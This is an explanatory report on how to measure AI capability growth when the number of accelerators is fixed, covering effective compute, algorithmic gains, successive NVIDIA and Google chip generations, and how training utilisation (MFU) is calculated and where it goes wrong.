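# Measuring AI capability growth per unit of hardware when the number of accelerators stays fixed

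## What is held fixed and what is measured

AI systems have improved partly because companies keep adding chips, partly because each new generation of chips is faster, and partly because researchers have learned to get more from each operation a chip performs. These chips are accelerators, which are processors built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Measuring capability growth per unit of hardware means leaving out the growth in the number of chips and measuring the progress that remains. An example is how fast a company's AI could improve if the company had 100,000 accelerators and could never own more.

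Such a company would be substantial, though not among the largest. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (2026) described xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as expanding from more than 200,000 GPUs to 555,000. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, puts the world total at about 20 million AI chips, citing Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. The imagined fleet is half a percent of that. Its owner would miss out on growth in the computing capacity of AI chips, which Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* put at about 3.3 times a year since 2022. That figure includes both extra chips and faster ones, and a freeze is only certain to rule out the extra chips.

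### Three meanings of "no more chips"

A company's hardware could be held fixed in three ways. The company might have to keep the same physical chips forever. It could then improve only by using them better or finding better methods, and its fleet would slowly shrink as chips failed. Or it might have to keep the same number of chips but be free to replace old ones with newer ones. Replacing every chip with one that does twice as many operations per second would double the fleet's speed. Or the limit might apply to total computing power. In that case, 50,000 of the faster chips would use up the same allowance as 100,000 old ones, so replacing the old chips would add no computing power. In this report, "fixed fleet" covers the first two cases, in which the number of chips does not grow. It excludes a limit on total computing power, which allows the number of chips to rise or fall.

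Which case applies usually depends on the practical reason for asking. The most familiar reason is a shortage. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reported that there were too few chips to fill the data centres under construction, and Broadband Breakfast listed electricity, grid connections and memory among the other limits on supply. A company that cannot buy chips has to keep using the ones it has. A company short of electricity can still replace old chips with new ones, provided the new ones draw no more power in total. Few shortages are absolute, however, and they also raise prices. The price of renting Nvidia's H100, a GPU launched in 2022, on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*.

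Export controls can work as limits on total computing power. The American rule of 16 November 2026, described in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre that will give companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is roughly 750 H100s, or fewer of any faster chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further, combining a cap on the operations in a training run with restrictions on research into algorithms, because better algorithms would weaken the cap.

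There is also a theoretical reason to hold hardware fixed. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, separate hardware advances, which usually take years of manufacturing and construction, from software advances, which a company can use almost immediately. They ask whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress dramatically through software alone. The answer depends partly on whether research labour can substitute for computing power, and the evidence on that is thin. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two economic models to data from four AI companies. Labour and computing power were substitutes in one model but complements in the other, which accounts for the growing size of leading AI models.

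### From arithmetic to a trained model

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it does per second, written FLOP/s. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its behaviour, until its output fits the training data. The total FLOP this takes is the model's training compute. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers. A company uses its chips for training, inference and research experiments, so chip time used to serve customers is not available for training.

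Most of the classic measurements concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text and code. Researchers then test the model on text they kept out of the training data. The pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p over the tokens in that text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39, and raising that probability to one half would lower the loss to 0.69. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on the company's internal code, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and the company's recent models are below 0.8.

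A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts loss from the size of the run. Epoch AI used a well-known version, from work by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, in a forecasting model:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model could avoid, because some of the text is unpredictable. The other two terms are the avoidable error from having too small a model or too little data. With the central estimates of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, doubling the parameters removes about 21% of the model-size term, and doubling the data removes about 18% of the data term. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so doubling both takes about four times the compute. Each further fourfold increase removes about a fifth of the remaining avoidable error, so equal multiples of compute produce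 smaller and smaller reductions in loss.

Researchers can also use the law to measure a new method's improvement in units of compute, by calculating how much compute the old method would have needed to reach the same loss.

### The identity

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) named this measure compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The researcher starts with a model trained by the old method with compute C, applies the improvement at the same C, and records the higher performance. The researcher then estimates the compute C′ that the old method would have needed to match that performance. The gain is C′/C. It can also be calculated from the compute saved at a fixed level of performance. If the old method needs 10 units of compute to reach some level and the new one needs 5, the gain is 2.

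Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain, Epoch AI explains in a newsletter on software progress. Writing out what goes into training compute gives an identity that covers every source of improvement in a fleet:

**effective compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × running time × compute-equivalent gain**

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into arithmetic the model needs. For example, if the 100,000 chips each have a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, utilisation is 40%, and a training run lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the first four factors multiply to about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. With a method whose gain is 2, the chips do the same amount of work, but the old method would need about 7 × 10^26 FLOP to match the result.

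The limits on the fleet translate into limits on particular factors:

| Factor | Same physical chips | Same number, with replacement | Same total computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Fixed, apart from failures | Fixed | Can change |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip | Fixed | Can rise | Can rise if the number falls to match |
| Utilisation | Can rise, to 100% at most | Can rise, to 100% at most | Can rise, to 100% at most |
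| Running time | Can rise, within limits | Can rise, within limits | Can rise, within limits |
| Compute-equivalent gain | Can rise | Can rise | Can rise |

A cap on a training run's FLOP is tighter than any of these because it fixes the product of the first four factors and leaves only the gain free to vary.

Utilisation and running time have ceilings, so they can raise a fleet's output but cannot sustain its growth. Much of the past growth in training compute came from sources that a fixed fleet lacks or would soon exhaust. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites Epoch AI's breakdown for leading models since 2018, in which the number of chips grew about 1.7 times a year, the length of training runs 1.5 times and the speed of chips 1.4 times. The three rates multiply to about 3.6, somewhat below the four to five times a year that the same article gives for total training compute,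 so they are rough. Without additional chips, the product falls to 2.1. Training runs cannot keep lengthening at that rate for long either, because a three-month run that grew by half every year would last almost two years after five years. That leaves about 1.4 times a year from faster chips, if the company may buy them, plus whatever the compute-equivalent gain adds.

The identity is useful only if each improvement is counted in it once. A program that keeps the chips busier on the same calculation raises utilisation, while a training method that needs fewer operations raises the gain. Measurements in dollars or days mix the two. OpenAI noted in its 2020 post *AI and Efficiency* that the dollar cost of training also reflects better hardware, higher utilisation and changes in cloud infrastructure. Improvements in data are harder to classify, because cleaner training text can lower the compute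 a model needs just as a new algorithm can, and estimates from published models often combine both into a single gain.

### What the gain depends on

OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency* also suggested that compute in 2012 and compute in 2019 differ as dollars from different years do, so comparing them requires something like an inflation adjustment. By 2019, matching AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, took 44 times less compute than training the original had. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) combined such savings with the growth in compute. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, and the paper estimated that their effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold, which implies a factor of 25 from better methods.

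A compute-equivalent gain depends on the level of performance and on the older method chosen for comparison, called the reference algorithm, much as an inflation figure depends on the base year and the goods in the basket. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore write the gain as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. In the small example above, f(10) = 2, but f(1,000) may be different. If the new method needed only 100 units where the old one needed 1,000, the gain at that size would be 10, and researchers would call the improvement scale-dependent. Because gains can vary with scale, a company whose training runs have stopped growing cannot count on a gain that someone else measured on a much larger run.

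Effective compute has other weaknesses as a single number. *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation, points out that it ignores the difference between calculations that many chips can share and calculations that must happen one after another. Effective compute also treats reaching an old capability with less compute as equivalent to progress at the frontier. For example, distillation trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI observes that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reduce the compute needed to reach existing capabilities, but it does not make higher ones reachable at 10^25 FLOP. Effective compute is still useful for a company's planning, as long as the company knows whether it has reduced the compute needed for an old capability or advanced the frontier.

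### What "output per accelerator" can mean

In industry, output per machine is a count of finished goods, but for accelerators it can refer to at least three quantities, which can change at different rates.

The simplest measure is the number of operations performed. In the example above, the 100,000 chips would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year of continuous work. This number depends on the hardware and its utilisation, so a better algorithm does not change it.

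Another measure is the number of models trained to a given level. If reaching that level takes the 100-day run described earlier, the fleet can train between three and four such models a year. A method with a gain of 2 raises this to about seven with the same number of operations. Most companies would use the saved compute to train a better model, run experiments or serve customers, rather than train more models to the same level.

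The last output is the number of useful answers served. A training method that halves training compute but leaves the model the same size does not raise this output, since each answer takes as much computation as before. A chip with more memory may serve many more answers with only a modest rise in peak arithmetic speed. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, describes Epoch AI's comparison of all the AI chips sold by mid-2026 with those sold by mid-2025. Peak speed in 8-bit operations, a low-precision kind of arithmetic, grew 2.6 times. The estimated capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6 times, so capacity per unit of peak speed grew about 1.8 times. The serving figure comes from a model of the hardware, and a check on one real system found about half the calculated throughput. The figure also doesn't measure usefulness. A wrong answer can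 take as many operations as a right one, so counting useful answers requires a standard of quality as well as a count of tokens.

Capability has no natural unit. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores 4, but that calling them 50% better would be absurd. Test scores for AI models have the same problem. Converting them into equivalent amounts of training compute gives them a unit but doesn't solve the problem. Davidson and colleagues warn that an improvement can match the effect of five times the training compute on one test without being as useful overall, because extra compute tends to help across many tasks and the improvement may help with only a few.

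Pretraining loss is more consistent over time, but it too is only a proxy for capability. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody knows how low the loss can go, and that reasoning step by step before answering makes a model far more capable without lowering its loss. With a fixed number of accelerators, a company's models could therefore learn to solve much harder problems while their pretraining loss stayed the same.

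## Measuring what a new chip generation adds

A company that may replace its chips but not add to them gains the extra performance of the newer chips. In the identity for effective compute, this gain appears as an increase in peak FLOP/s per chip, which manufacturers publish, but every chip has several peaks. The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and NVIDIA doubles both speeds in its headline figures by assuming sparsity, a pattern in which at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero and the chip can skip them. Training on ordinary, dense matrices can reach at most half the headline speed. A fair comparison between generations therefore needs dense speeds in the same number format.

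NVIDIA's latest generations all support 16-bit arithmetic, so it is the most useful common format. The table also lists lower-precision formats and one of Google's newest chips, the TPU 8t. One TFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s, and a dash marks a missing format or figure.

| | A100 | H100 | GB200, one GPU | Rubin | TPU 8t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Ampere, 2020 | Hopper, 2022 | Blackwell, 2024 | Rubin, 2026 | Eighth, 2026 |
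| 16-bit peak, dense (TFLOP/s) | 312 | 989 | 2,500 | 4,000 | – |
| 8-bit peak, dense (TFLOP/s) | 624 (integers only) | 1,979 | 5,000 | 17,500 | – |
| 4-bit floating-point peak (TFLOP/s) | – | – | 10,000 | 35,000 | 12,600 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 80 | 186 | 288 | 216 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 2.0 | 3.35 | 8 | 19.2 | 6.5 |
| Link to other GPUs (TB/s) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.0 | – |
| Maximum power (W) | 400 | 700 | 1,200 | – | – |
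| Price (2025 dollars) | about 13,000 | about 32,000 in early 2023, 29,000 in late 2024 | about 38,000 | – | – |

NVIDIA quotes 10,000 TFLOP/s at 16 bits for a GB200, but that product contains two GPUs and the figure assumes sparsity, so the table gives the dense speed of one GPU as a quarter of that, or 2,500 TFLOP/s. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, lists the same figure. NVIDIA's technical post of July 2026 gave Rubin a memory bandwidth of up to 22 TB/s and links of 3.6 TB/s. The table uses the lower figures from NVIDIA's later product page. The TPU figures are from Tom's Hardware. Most of the chips have no single list price, so the prices are Epoch AI's estimates of what buyers paid, or follow from the ratios it publishes.

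The gain from each generation depends on the denominator. These are the ratios at dense 16-bit speed, with prices taken from the quarter in which both chips were on sale and the newer one had just entered Epoch AI's data:

| Gain in 16-bit speed | A100 to H100 | H100 to GB200 | GB200 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per chip | 3.2× | 2.5× | 1.6× |
| Per watt | 1.8× | 1.5× | – |
| Per dollar | 1.3× | 1.9× | – |
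| Per piece of silicon | 3.2× | 1.3× | 1.6× |
| Per transistor | 2.1× | 1.0× | 1.0× |

From the A100 to the GB200, two generations later, the speed of a chip rose eightfold, while speed per watt and speed per dollar each rose about 2.7 times. How much a company gains from new chips depends on what limits its fleet. The imagined fleet of 100,000 accelerators, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s, is in effect a fleet of H100s with a maximum draw of 70 megawatts. If only the number of chips is fixed, replacing them all with GB200 GPUs multiplies the fleet's speed by 2.5. If the chips may draw no more than 70 megawatts in total, the company can run only about 58,000 of the new GPUs, which multiplies the fleet's speed by about 1.5.

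Rubin has no per-watt entry because NVIDIA's product page lists how many GPUs fit in a 100-megawatt site (40,000) rather than a power limit for one GPU. That works out to 2,500 W per GPU, but the figure includes a share of the power used by everything else on the site, so comparing it with the GB200's 1,200 W would make Rubin look less efficient than it is.

### Where the gains come from

Part of the gain comes from more transistors, which leave room for more arithmetic units. Tirumala and Wong (2024), presenting Blackwell at the Hot Chips conference, listed 54 billion transistors for the A100's generation and 80 billion for the H100's, on about the same area of silicon. Blackwell has 208 billion on twice the area, so its density is only about 1.3 times the H100's. The machines that print chips can expose only a limited area at once, and the H100 was already close to that limit, so NVIDIA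 joined two dies (separate pieces of silicon) into one GPU. Rubin also has two dies, with 336 billion transistors according to NVIDIA, and SemiAnalysis notes that it uses a newer manufacturing process.

Specialised units get more arithmetic out of each transistor. Neural networks mostly multiply and add large grids of numbers, called matrices, and the Tensor Cores that NVIDIA introduced in 2017 operate on small matrices directly. In every clock cycle, the first version multiplied two 4×4 matrices and added a third, which takes 64 multiply-and-add steps (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). Later versions handle larger matrices. Together, Tensor Cores and hardware for 16-bit numbers raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold.

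NVIDIA has also taken capacity away from other uses. Peak speed in dedicated 64-bit hardware, which scientific simulations need, fell from 67 TFLOP/s on the H100 to 40 on a GB200 GPU and 33 on Rubin. Gains from this kind of reallocation are limited, and they may have already ended for 16-bit speed, which has grown no faster than the number of transistors since the H100.

Most of the recent improvement beyond that has come from lower precision. A shorter number needs a smaller multiplier and less memory, and halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. The H100 added 8-bit floating point and Blackwell added 4-bit. Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as a GB200 GPU at 8 or 4 bits, and 1.6 times as fast at 16 bits. In Blackwell Ultra, the version of Blackwell in the GB300, NVIDIA raised the 4-bit speed by half with the same number of transistors and left the 8-bit speed unchanged.

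Four bits can represent only sixteen different values, so NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, gives each block of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor and each array a 32-bit one. The block factor adds half a bit per number, so each number takes about 4.5 bits. Compared with 8-bit numbers, this reduces memory use by a factor of about 1.8 rather than 2.

Comparing chips using different number formats can greatly overstate progress. NVIDIA's headline figure for Rubin is 50,000 TFLOP/s, for 4-bit inference with sparsity. That is fifty times the H100's dense 16-bit speed, but Rubin is only four times as fast as the H100 at dense 16-bit computation. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize "Huang's law", a claim about GPU progress named after NVIDIA's chief executive, for the same reason. It switches from 16 bits to 4 over time, which gives nearly double the rate of progress that they find. They also doubt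 that the number of bits can keep falling, which seems right, since a format with one or two bits can represent only two or four values.

Faster memory and links let a program get near a chip's peak speed more often, though they don't raise the peak itself. To keep an H100's 16-bit units busy, a calculation has to perform about 295 operations for every byte it fetches from memory, compared with about 153 on the A100. Rubin's faster memory lowers the 16-bit figure to about 208, but the 4-bit figure is about 1,800, so a program that moves to the fastest format can easily end up waiting for data. When a model is too large for one GPU, the GPUs have to exchange results at every step, so slow links can also keep them waiting.

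### Which gains need new software

Existing training programs can use extra silicon with little or no change, because a two-die GPU appears to the programmer as one device. Some new number formats are nearly as easy to adopt. On the A100, programs written for 32-bit numbers could use a faster format called TF32 without code changes, and programs that switched to 16-bit numbers could double the TF32 speed.

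Going down to 8 or 4 bits takes more work. The training software has to convert values to the smaller format, manage the scale factors and keep the most sensitive steps at higher precision, and the developers have to check that the model still learns as well. NVIDIA states that code optimised for Blackwell will carry over to Rubin, but a company that trains at 16 bits would still get the 1.6 and not the 3.5. Sparsity requires zeros in the right places, and NVIDIA offers Rubin's newest version of it as an option for inference, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Faster links help only to the extent that the software divides the model to use them.

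A company that cannot replace its H100s can still double their peak speed if it has been training at 16 bits and switches to 8. It can do this only once, because the H100 has no 4-bit floating-point hardware. In the identity, the doubling belongs in peak FLOP/s per chip, measured at the format the run uses, and any harm to the model belongs in the compute-equivalent gain. Treating the switch as an algorithmic improvement as well would count the doubling twice.

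### What counts as one accelerator

When NVIDIA put two dies in one GPU, the number of GPUs stopped measuring the amount of silicon. Del Sozzo and colleagues count a multi-die GPU as a single device and note that a few NVIDIA boards from the 2010s already carried several dies, though with much slower connections between them. Their choice is reasonable for a study of products, but it affects the results. The GB200's GPU is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, but each of its dies is only 1.3 times as fast.

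NVIDIA has counted GPUs both by package and by die. The 72 in "GB200 NVL72", the name of its Blackwell rack, is the number of GPU packages, which contain 144 dies. When NVIDIA announced the Rubin rack in 2025, it used the name NVL144, as in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server*. The rack's announced 4-bit speed of 3.6 million TFLOP/s is exactly 72 times that of one two-die Rubin GPU, so it still had 72 packages and the new name counted dies. At the CES trade show in January 2026, NVIDIA went back to counting packages and called the rack NVL72, according to Lockwood's notes on computing hardware. Rubin Ultra, which Lockwood lists for the second half of 2027, is to have four dies per GPU, so a planned rack called NVL576 would contain 144 packages if its name counts dies.

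A limit on the number of accelerators is therefore weak. The company with 100,000 H100s could replace them with 100,000 Rubin Ultras and stay within the limit, even though it would then own 400,000 dies. Google is moving in the same direction. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes a coming chip, the TPU 8i Max, with double the compute and memory bandwidth of the TPU 8i and twice the silicon in the same rack space.

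Electricity would be the more likely obstacle. The maximum power of 100,000 chips doubles from 70 megawatts for the H100 to 140 megawatts for Blackwell Ultra, and at NVIDIA's ratio of GPUs to site power, 100,000 Rubin GPUs would need a 250-megawatt site. A power limit also has some slack, since NVIDIA expects better power management to fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same supply. ServeTheHome reported that at the 2026 Hot Chips conference, NVIDIA gave Rubin's headline specifications for a whole 100-megawatt site rather than for a single GPU.

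### H100-equivalents

Analysts often count chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by the H100's. The result depends heavily on which peak they use. A Rubin GPU equals 4 H100s at 16 bits, about 9 at 8 bits, and about 18 if each chip runs in its fastest dense format. It has 3.6 times the H100's memory capacity, 5.7 times its memory bandwidth and 3.3 times its link speed, so a program that mostly waits for other GPUs may benefit less than any of the peak-speed ratios suggest.

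Converting to H100-equivalents also hides whether the number of chips changed, which is the information that matters most when studying a fixed fleet. A fleet that grows from 100,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents may have added 300,000 H100s, or it may have replaced every chip with a Rubin without increasing the number of chips.

Multiplying peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operation reduces the dependence on format. The result is called total processing performance, which the American export rule and Epoch AI both use. It stays the same when a chip doubles its speed by halving the bits. The adjustment works less well when a maker speeds up only one format. Epoch AI rates the GB300 about a third higher per dollar than the GB200, although the two have the same 8-bit speed. This is probably because the GB300's 15,000 TFLOP/s at 4 bits gives a larger product than its 5,000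 at 8 bits, which would make one GB300 GPU equivalent to 3.8 H100s instead of 2.5.

### Long-run trends

Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted exponential trends to 102 NVIDIA datacentre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. For the fastest GPU of each year, 16-bit speed grew 69% a year, price 23% and power 9%. Speed therefore grew 55% a year per watt and about 37% a year per dollar, before adjusting for inflation. Memory size and bandwidth each grew about 30% a year. Across all 102 GPUs, 16-bit speed doubled every 1.4 years and memory every 3.3 to 3.4 years.

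The eightfold gain from the A100 to the GB200 took about four years, which is 68% a year and almost exactly on the long-run trend. But more of the gain than usual came from higher power. Maximum power tripled in those four years, growing about 32% a year against the historical 9%, while speed per watt grew only about 28% a year, half the historical rate. This difference would hardly matter to a company with a fixed number of chips and plenty of electricity.

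The 69% also includes a one-time tenfold jump from 16-bit support and Tensor Cores. GPUs before 2016 had no 16-bit hardware, so the study uses their 32-bit speeds for those years and fits the trend across the jump. Without that factor of ten, growth over the 18 years would be roughly 48% a year, which is still fast and a more cautious basis for projecting future chips.

Epoch AI measures performance per dollar from actual purchases. For each quarter since 2023 it calculates

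performance per dollar = Σ(performance × units sold) / Σ(price × units sold)

where the sums run over 24 types of chip. A chip on which buyers spend a great deal counts for more than one that sells in small numbers. The result grew about 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It barely moved until mid-2024, when buyers were still mostly choosing H100s, and then roughly doubled each year as they switched to Blackwell. It is thus a record of what companies bought, which can lag behind what they could have bought. Google's and Amazon's chips score very well (a TPU v6e delivers almost six times the performance per dollar of an H100), partly because Epoch AI prices them at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. NVIDIA's prices include NVIDIA's own margin.

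Epoch AI also found that the total installed computing power of NVIDIA's chips grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year from 2019 to late 2024, while Emberson's figure for all makers since 2022 is 3.3. Epoch's data allow a rough split between growth from more chips and growth from faster ones. Assuming that every Ampere chip was an A100 and every Hopper chip an H100, and leaving out older generations, the number of chips rose from about 2.4 million in late 2022 to 5.7 million two years later, or by a factor of about 1.5 a year. Average speed per chip also rose by a factor of about 1.5 a year, close to the 1.4 in the breakdown of leading training runs. On these figures, holding the number of chips fixed would have removed about half of the growth in NVIDIA computing power, measured in doublings, provided that owners could still have obtained the new chips.

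### Peak speed and real work

All these ratios use peak performance, which no training run reaches. Epoch AI warns that real performance depends on the software, the model's design, memory, and the network, and can differ a good deal from the specification sheet. Del Sozzo and colleagues accept this but defend peak figures because makers define them the same way for every product, no benchmark covers GPUs from 2007 to 2025, and peak figures allow a researcher to look at arithmetic and memory separately.

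The defence is sound for long trends, provided that programs reach a similar share of the peak from one generation to the next. They may not, because 16-bit speed among each year's fastest GPUs has outgrown memory bandwidth by 30% a year, which should leave more programs short of data. But peak speeds can also understate the gain. In a December 2025 headline on its *Blackwell Ultra* page, NVIDIA advertises training three times as fast on Blackwell as on the previous generation, more than the 2.5 times that the 16-bit peaks suggest. It also advertises nearly double the performance per dollar, close to the 1.9 times calculated from Epoch AI's prices. For Rubin, NVIDIA projects that training a very large model will take a quarter as many GPUs as on the GB200, a fourfold gain per GPU and more than the peak ratio at any of the three formats. Until there are measured results, such as those from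 the MLPerf training benchmark, a company that trains at 16 bits would do better to plan on a gain of 1.6 times.

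## Measuring how much of a chip's peak speed is used

Engineers calculate a training run's utilisation, often called model FLOPs utilisation or MFU, from the number of tokens the run processes each second:

**utilisation = 6 × parameters × tokens per second / (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)**

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many.

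NVIDIA's 2025 benchmark run of Llama 3.1 405B provides an example. This model from Meta is dense, meaning that it uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, so each token takes about 2.43 × 10^12 FLOP. NVIDIA reported a speed of up to 1,960 TFLOP/s per GPU on GB200s. That corresponds to about 807 tokens per second per GPU, or 413,000 for the 512 GPUs in one of its runs. At the dense 16-bit peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s, the calculation is:

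(2.43 × 10^12 × 413,000) / (512 × 2.5 × 10^15) = 78%

But NVIDIA trained the model mainly with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, so the chips reached only 39% of their available speed. Meta's original training of Llama 3.1 on H100s reached 38–43%, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). Benchmark runs last minutes or hours, and engineers tune them heavily. Long training runs can reach a much smaller share of the peak. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a steady 21% of the 16-bit peak for a pretraining run on NVIDIA's B300.

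The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares tokens with one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a term for it that grows with the length of the text. Attention was about 2% of the arithmetic in the Beam run, but it is 22% in an example from *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), which uses a model with about 8 billion parameters and sequences of 8,192 tokens. Two teams can therefore report noticeably different utilisation for the same run if only one of them counts attention.

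### How the figure can mislead

When memory is short, a training program may discard intermediate results and recalculate them in the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from 6 operations per parameter to 8. If the chip runs at 60% of its peak speed, the necessary operations use only 45% of the peak. Utilisation should count only the 45%, because otherwise repeating work could raise the score.

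Sparse models cause a larger error. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, so the formula should use the number of parameters active for each token. NVIDIA trained DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, at 6,338 tokens per second per GB300 GPU. Putting all 671 billion into the formula gives about 25,500 TFLOP/s, well above even the chip's 4-bit peak of 15,000. NVIDIA reported 1,648. The measuring tool in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) uses active parameters but switches to the total when the active count is missing, which could greatly inflate the result.

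A change of number format can also push the figure above 100%. When NVIDIA moved its Llama 3.1 405B benchmark from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic, training on the same kind of GPU became up to 1.4 times as fast. Utilisation would rise from 78% to about 110% when measured against the 16-bit peak, but fall from 39% to about 27% when measured against the peak of the format in use. *Format-Aware Fusion* scores 4-bit runs against the 16-bit peak and treats the result as a measure of training speed, which is reasonable as long as nobody reads it as the share of the chip in use.

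Even the published peak can be wrong. In tests for *LLMQ* (2025), a single large matrix multiplication, which is close to ideal work for a GPU, reached three quarters of the GPU's advertised speed on NVIDIA's L40S and slightly more than the advertised speed on two consumer GPUs.

### What wastes a chip's time

A chip is often waiting for data from its own memory. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) explains that ordinary monitoring software may not reveal this, because it can show the GPU as busy while the GPU is doing little arithmetic. The GPU may also be waiting for the server's CPU to send instructions. NVIDIA removed that delay from its mixture-of-experts benchmarks by recording a whole training step for the GPU to run by itself. Combined with merging small operations, this made training more than 8% faster for DeepSeek-V3 and nearly twice as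 fast for GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model.

Chips also wait for results from one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts the overhead of one common kind of exchange at 10–15% on 64 GPUs, and warns that scattering a job at random across a 512-GPU cluster can make it two to three times slower. Software can hide much of the delay by sending one set of results while the chip calculates the next. NVIDIA gained 8% on DeepSeek-V3 by doing this more thoroughly.

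Developers also split a large model's layers among groups of chips, called pipeline stages, and pass small batches of data from one stage to the next. The last stage is idle until the first batch reaches it, and the first stage is idle after it finishes its last batch. With p equally fast stages and m batches per step, each stage is idle for (p − 1)/(m + p − 1) of the time. For 8 stages and 32 batches, that is 18%. Using more batches reduces the idle time, but uneven stages add to it because every stage waits for the slowest. Evening out the stages gained NVIDIA another 4% on DeepSeek-V3.

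Long runs also lose time to failures. Engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, so that a run can resume from a recent one. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* describes software that finds slow or broken machines before they delay the rest. In the Beam run, slow steps after restarts lowered average utilisation from 21% to 18%, not counting time when the whole run was down. In the identity for effective compute, a company can count such downtime as lower utilisation or as less running time, but should not count it as both.

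### FlashAttention

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, shows how software can reduce the time a chip loses waiting for memory. Attention scores each token against every other token, turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1 (softmax), and uses the weights to average a set of vectors called values. For 8,192 tokens there are 67 million scores, which take up 134 MB at 16 bits each, and a model does this in many parallel "heads" in every layer.

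A simple program writes the scores to the chip's main memory, reads them back to calculate the weights, then writes the weights and reads them back. With vectors of 128 numbers, the program moves 537 MB and performs about 3.4 × 10^10 FLOP. On an H100, the transfers take about 160 microseconds and the arithmetic takes about 35 microseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

FlashAttention handles the scores in blocks small enough to stay in the chip's fast internal memory. The difficulty is that softmax needs the total of a whole row, while the program sees only one block at a time. It therefore keeps three running quantities for each row: the largest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials (ℓ) and the weighted sum of the values (o). When a block with scores s_j and values v_j arrives, it updates them:

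m′ = max(m, largest s_j)

ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) ℓ + Σ e^(s_j − m′)

o′ = e^(m − m′) o + Σ e^(s_j − m′) v_j

The factor e^(m − m′) corrects the earlier sums whenever a larger score turns up. After the last block, o/ℓ equals the simple program's weighted average, apart from rounding. The program never writes the full table of scores to main memory. The inputs and output total only 8.4 MB, so arithmetic becomes the limit, even though real programs read some of that data more than once. At best, this step would take 35 microseconds instead of 160.

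FlashAttention recalculates the attention scores in the backward pass instead of storing them. It does more arithmetic than the simple program but still finishes sooner. Utilisation doesn't count repeated work, so the measured improvement comes entirely from the time saved.

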